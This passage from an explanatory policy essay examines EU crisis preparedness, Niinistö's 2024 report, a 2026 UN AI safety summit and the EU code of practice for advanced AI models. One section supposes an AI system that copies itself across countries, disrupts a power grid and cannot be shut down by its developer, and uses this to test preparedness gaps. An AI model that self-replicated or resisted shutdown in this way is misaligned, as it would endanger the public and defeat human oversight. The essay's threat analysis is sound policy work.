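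Two weeks later, on 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres complained that governments were too often "playing catch-up", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She probably meant the appeal, since Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

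Many participants in Bridgetown also worried about having too little AI. They proposed regional pools of computer chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, and the summit called for more investment in AI in the Global South. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so the next secretary-general will be largely responsible for getting governments to agree on the framework.

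## The 2024 report on Europe's preparedness

Niinistö's report to the European Commission, which can propose EU laws, was published on 30 October 2024. It is 164 pages long and contains around 80 recommendations. AI gets little space in published accounts of the report, where it appears mainly as a technology in which Europe must not fall further behind. When Niinistö presented the report in London, he also counted AI among the threats to Europe, but he did not warn that humans could lose control of it.

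### Mandate and main argument

Von der Leyen and Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, requested the report, *Safer Together* (Niinistö, 2024). They asked Niinistö to analyse current risks, anticipate future threats, make preparedness part of every policy field and show how civilian and military resources could work together. They also asked him to plan cooperation among public, private and international partners and suggest how societies could become more resilient. They did not name any technology in these tasks, though he could cover one when anticipating future threats.

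His main argument was that Europeans should think of "single security" the way they already think of the single market. In January 2025 he explained the idea at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London. He said that NATO's leaders promise to protect every inch of NATO territory, but EU leaders, many of whom are the same people, make no such promise about the EU.

Euronews (2024) reported that Niinistö had found two main gaps. The EU had no clear plan for an armed attack on a member state, and its institutions lacked a working system for acting together in a crisis. The Wilson Center's *Niinistö Report* highlights his report's point that most crises are not military and do not need a military response. Niinistö therefore wanted the EU to prepare for all kinds of hazards at once, much as Finland does under comprehensive security.

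Lazarou and Politis Lamprou (2025), in *EU preparedness*, a briefing for the European Parliament, list his main proposals. They include:

- a target for people to be able to manage on their own for 72 hours in a crisis
- a strategy for stockpiling, with financial incentives to store spare parts and raw materials or find more suppliers
- a possible EU Preparedness Law with common standards and measurable long-term targets
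- a European Civil Defence Mechanism to coordinate the armed forces and civilian services
- a security and preparedness check on EU legislation
- an intelligence cooperation service

Niinistö also wanted at least 20 per cent of the EU budget to contribute to security and crisis preparedness. That would be more than €200 billion of the EU's seven-year budget of just over €1 trillion. But "contribute to" is a loose term. A railway bridge strong enough to carry tanks might count, even if the EU would have paid for it anyway.

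### AI in the report and in his presentation

The report's clearest recommendation on AI is that the EU should consider defence and dual-use (both civilian and military) needs when it funds research on AI and quantum computing. According to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute's *EU should strengthen dual-use research and innovation, high profile report says*, Niinistö's aim was to reduce dependencies and stop Europe from "lagging further behind the leading powers". The recommendation treats AI as an industrial and military need, and too little of it as the danger.

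*President Niinistö’s security report overlooks the following three tensions*, from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, likewise mentions dependence on critical technologies as one of the long-term changes Niinistö considered. None of the proposals that Lazarou and Politis Lamprou list is specifically about AI. Some, such as extending the EU's laws on critical infrastructure and network security to more sectors, would help against attackers who use it.

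At Chatham House, Niinistö mentioned AI twice. He first listed it among the hybrid, cyber and space threats that were making the security interests of companies and governments more alike. Companies had the technology and governments had the intelligence, he said, so they needed enough trust to talk to each other. He had drawn much the same conclusion from his trip to the US West Coast in 2023.

He then asked what war would look like in a "hybrid AI world", where it would no longer be fought with tanks and cannons. His example was the unmarked Russian soldiers who appeared in Crimea in 2014 and took the peninsula before others understood who they were. The example did not involve AI, but it shows that he was worried about the misuse of AI by an enemy whose attack people fail to recognise.

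Niinistö ended his London talk by recalling that he met Putin, Trump and Xi in 2019 and wondered how three men could hold the fate of most of humanity in their hands. He said the only answer was for Europe to be strong. He had made a similar remark at Kultaranta in 2023, and the London remark makes it more likely that he meant only politicians then too.

Niinistö's London remarks, the proposals listed for the Parliament and the European Commission's summary of the report, *Strengthening Europe’s civil and military preparedness and readiness*, do not mention loss of control. The full 164-page report may mention it, but any such mention does not seem to have led to a major recommendation.

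### An attack on a power grid

Electricity is a good test of the recommendations because Russia has targeted power infrastructure heavily in its war against Ukraine. Europe's own power system faces growing physical, cyber and hybrid threats, according to Fortum's *Europe needs a resilient electricity system to withstand rising threats* (2026). Suppose a hostile intelligence service uses AI to find flaws in the software that runs one EU country's substations, and cuts off power to several million people in January.

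Anticipation would start years earlier. EU law already requires the electricity sector to prepare for such risks, and AI can help it do so. *Power Grid Vulnerabilities from the Perspective of Hybrid Influence* describes R-GRID, a project NATO funded from 2024 to 2026 to build an AI-based simulator of attacks on energy networks. The simulator was meant to show which weaknesses an attacker would probably exploit and where repairs would be most urgent.

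Niinistö also proposed "preparedness by design", which means considering crises when drafting a law instead of adding protection later. A law drafted this way might require grid operators to keep manual controls that work without a network connection. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, gave a reason for acting early when he spoke beside Niinistö in London. He said Britain had installed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei before it thought about security, and removing it had proved extremely expensive.

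The country would depend on others for warning, since a foreign intelligence agency might notice the preparations or a software company might find the flaw. The intelligence cooperation service and closer ties with companies are supposed to get that information to the grid operator in time. Niinistö also wanted a European network against sabotage, according to Agence Europe's *Former Finnish President Sauli Niinistö proposes to significantly improve EU's civil and defence preparedness*.

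Once the power fails, the EU's Emergency Response Coordination Centre can receive the country's requests for help and organise deliveries, including field hospitals from a common reserve. Ministers can coordinate through the Council's crisis mechanism. Households that can manage for 72 hours give the authorities time to help people who can't. Meanwhile, governments would try to identify the attacker and decide how to retaliate.

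In the recovery phase, engineers would remove the attackers' software, replace damaged equipment from stocks and restore power area by area. Companies have recovered from serious attacks before. Elisabeth Braw of the Atlantic Council told the London audience that the Russian NotPetya virus had essentially taken the shipping company Maersk offline for six days in 2017, and that Maersk afterwards advertised its stronger defences.

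Suppose that nobody ordered the attack. An AI system has copied itself to computers in several countries and keeps disrupting the grid, and its developer cannot shut it down. The immediate response would still work fairly well, because hospitals need emergency power whatever caused the blackout. Manual controls would be at least as useful as before, because they would let operators disconnect the grid from the networks the AI uses.

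Anticipation and warning would only partly work. Spying on hostile states would reveal little, because the best evidence would be in the developer's own test results. Governments would need the developer to report a problem with its own product, which it might be reluctant to do. The trust Niinistö wanted between companies and governments could help, but he was thinking of cases where both face the same enemy.

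Deterrence would not work at all in this case, although the Commission lists discouraging "threat actors" first among the benefits of preparedness. Sanctions and military threats only influence someone who fears them. Governments could pressure the developer, but the developer already wants to stop the system.

Recovery would be the hardest part, because it depends on the attack ending. NotPetya also spread between computers by itself, but it could not switch to a new method once companies had fixed the vulnerabilities it used. A capable AI system might find another way into the grid after each repair, until the spare parts ran out. Ending the attack would require finding and shutting down every copy of the system, with help from data centre operators and governments outside Europe, but none of the main proposals provides for this.

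### Cost, national powers and intelligence

Most critics of the report were concerned with more ordinary problems, such as funding. *The Niinistö report on preparedness* (2024), a comment from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, says that Niinistö did not specify where the money for the 20 per cent target would come from. Eunews reported that he answered worries about cost by saying preparedness was cheaper than a major crisis. This is often true, but it depends on how likely the crisis is and how much damage a given measure would prevent. At Chatham House he said that, fortunately, finding the money had not been his task. He also questioned whether Europe spent its defence money well, since it had far fewer tanks and fighter aircraft than in 1990.

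Critics disagreed about whether his recommendations went too far or not far enough on national powers. *EU Unprepared for Crises*, from the Polish research institute PISM, said that some of them went beyond the EU's powers. The EU can only support its members in civil protection, and its institutions have limited power over foreign and security policy. The European Conservative's *Official Report Calls on Brussels to Build CIA-Style EU Intelligence Agency* warned that Brussels would gain power at the expense of national sovereignty. But FIIA thought that his report offered only minor adjustments, and attributed this caution to national sovereignty.

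Niinistö answered that the common threat was bringing member states closer together. His boldest proposal here was to decide foreign and security policy by qualified majority, so that one government could no longer block the rest. Every government would first have to agree to that change, including any that wanted to keep its veto.

The proposed intelligence service attracted the most attention. Niinistö proposed cooperation between existing national agencies, so calling it "CIA-style" is an exaggeration. According to the Atlantic Council, he called a fully developed service a long-term objective. Eunews reported that von der Leyen was cautious about the service and about joint borrowing for defence.

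Joshi said in London that some EU governments were moving openly towards Russia, and that no respectable intelligence service would give them its most sensitive information. Niinistö replied that the EU sometimes had to make security decisions very quickly and needed information to do so. He suggested building on the trust between agencies that already worked together, as far as they and their governments were ready.

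This answers the sovereignty objection, since no state would have to share anything. But it does not really answer Joshi, because the proposed service would work for all member states, including some that others distrust. In the power grid example, the agency that discovered the attack might prefer to warn the target country directly.

Sitra made a criticism that matters more for AI. It argued that Niinistö concentrated on the present and the medium term, although decisions made during a crisis also shape the more distant future. In 2024 that focus made it natural to put Russia first, and easy to treat AI as something existing enemies might use while leaving aside what much more capable systems might do.

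### What the EU adopted

The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief presented the Preparedness Union Strategy on 26 March 2025. It has 30 key actions, with deadlines up to 2028, and largely takes its objectives from Niinistö's report, according to Lazarou and Politis Lamprou. Some of his proposals became more tentative in the strategy. For example, the Commission promised only to assess whether a Preparedness Law was necessary and feasible.

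The actions cover seven areas, from foresight and the protection of vital services to cooperation with companies and foreign partners. AI is not one of them. The Commission's work programme had named cyber threats and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as new dangers to address. According to EUbusiness, the strategy includes emerging technologies as a field for cooperation with partners such as NATO. An "all-hazards" approach could in principle include an AI system that nobody can stop, but only if planners considered that risk.

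The EU's Internal Security Strategy followed on 1 April 2025. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre paper *How will emerging technologies reshape EU internal security?* (2025) introduces the strategy with the view that technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that its effects depend on how people use it. This view fits the misuse of AI much better than the loss of control over it.

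The EU's priorities in this field were much the same a year later. In March 2026, it held a conference to mark the strategy's first anniversary. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU hosts high-level conference to mark one year of its Preparedness Union strategy* listed technological risks among the reasons for the strategy, but EU Reporter (2026) wrote that the conference would focus on the lessons of Russia's war and on wildfires.

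According to the European Parliament's *Report on European Defence Readiness 2030*, the Commission has proposed €115.7 billion for defence and space in 2028–2034, five times as much as in the previous period, and €15.7 billion for moving troops and equipment across Europe. Together these sums are less than a tenth of the proposed budget, though spending on civil protection and other areas could also count towards Niinistö's 20 per cent.

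Niinistö continued to work on defence, chairing the task force behind *More Europe in Defence* (Blockmans, Arnold and colleagues, 2026), a report by four research institutes published in May 2026.

### The code of practice for AI models

The EU does address loss of control in its rules for AI companies. The AI Act, its main law on AI, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission has named loss of control over a model as one such risk, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

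The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these obligations. The Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but a developer that rejects it still has to meet the obligations in some other way.

Under the code, developers must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University:

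- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers first identify how a model could cause such harm, then estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. If they find the risk unacceptable, they have to reduce it and repeat the assessment until every risk is acceptable. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, they are expected to do this before major decisions, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. The code therefore also covers models before their release, as does the shutdown promise in the Paris declaration.

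The code covers the part of anticipation missing from the power grid example by making companies look for danger in their own systems. Its weakness is that the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, even though a commercial rival may be about to release a similar model. If the developer misjudges the risk, the consequences fall on grid operators, hospitals and the other services Niinistö's report was meant to protect.
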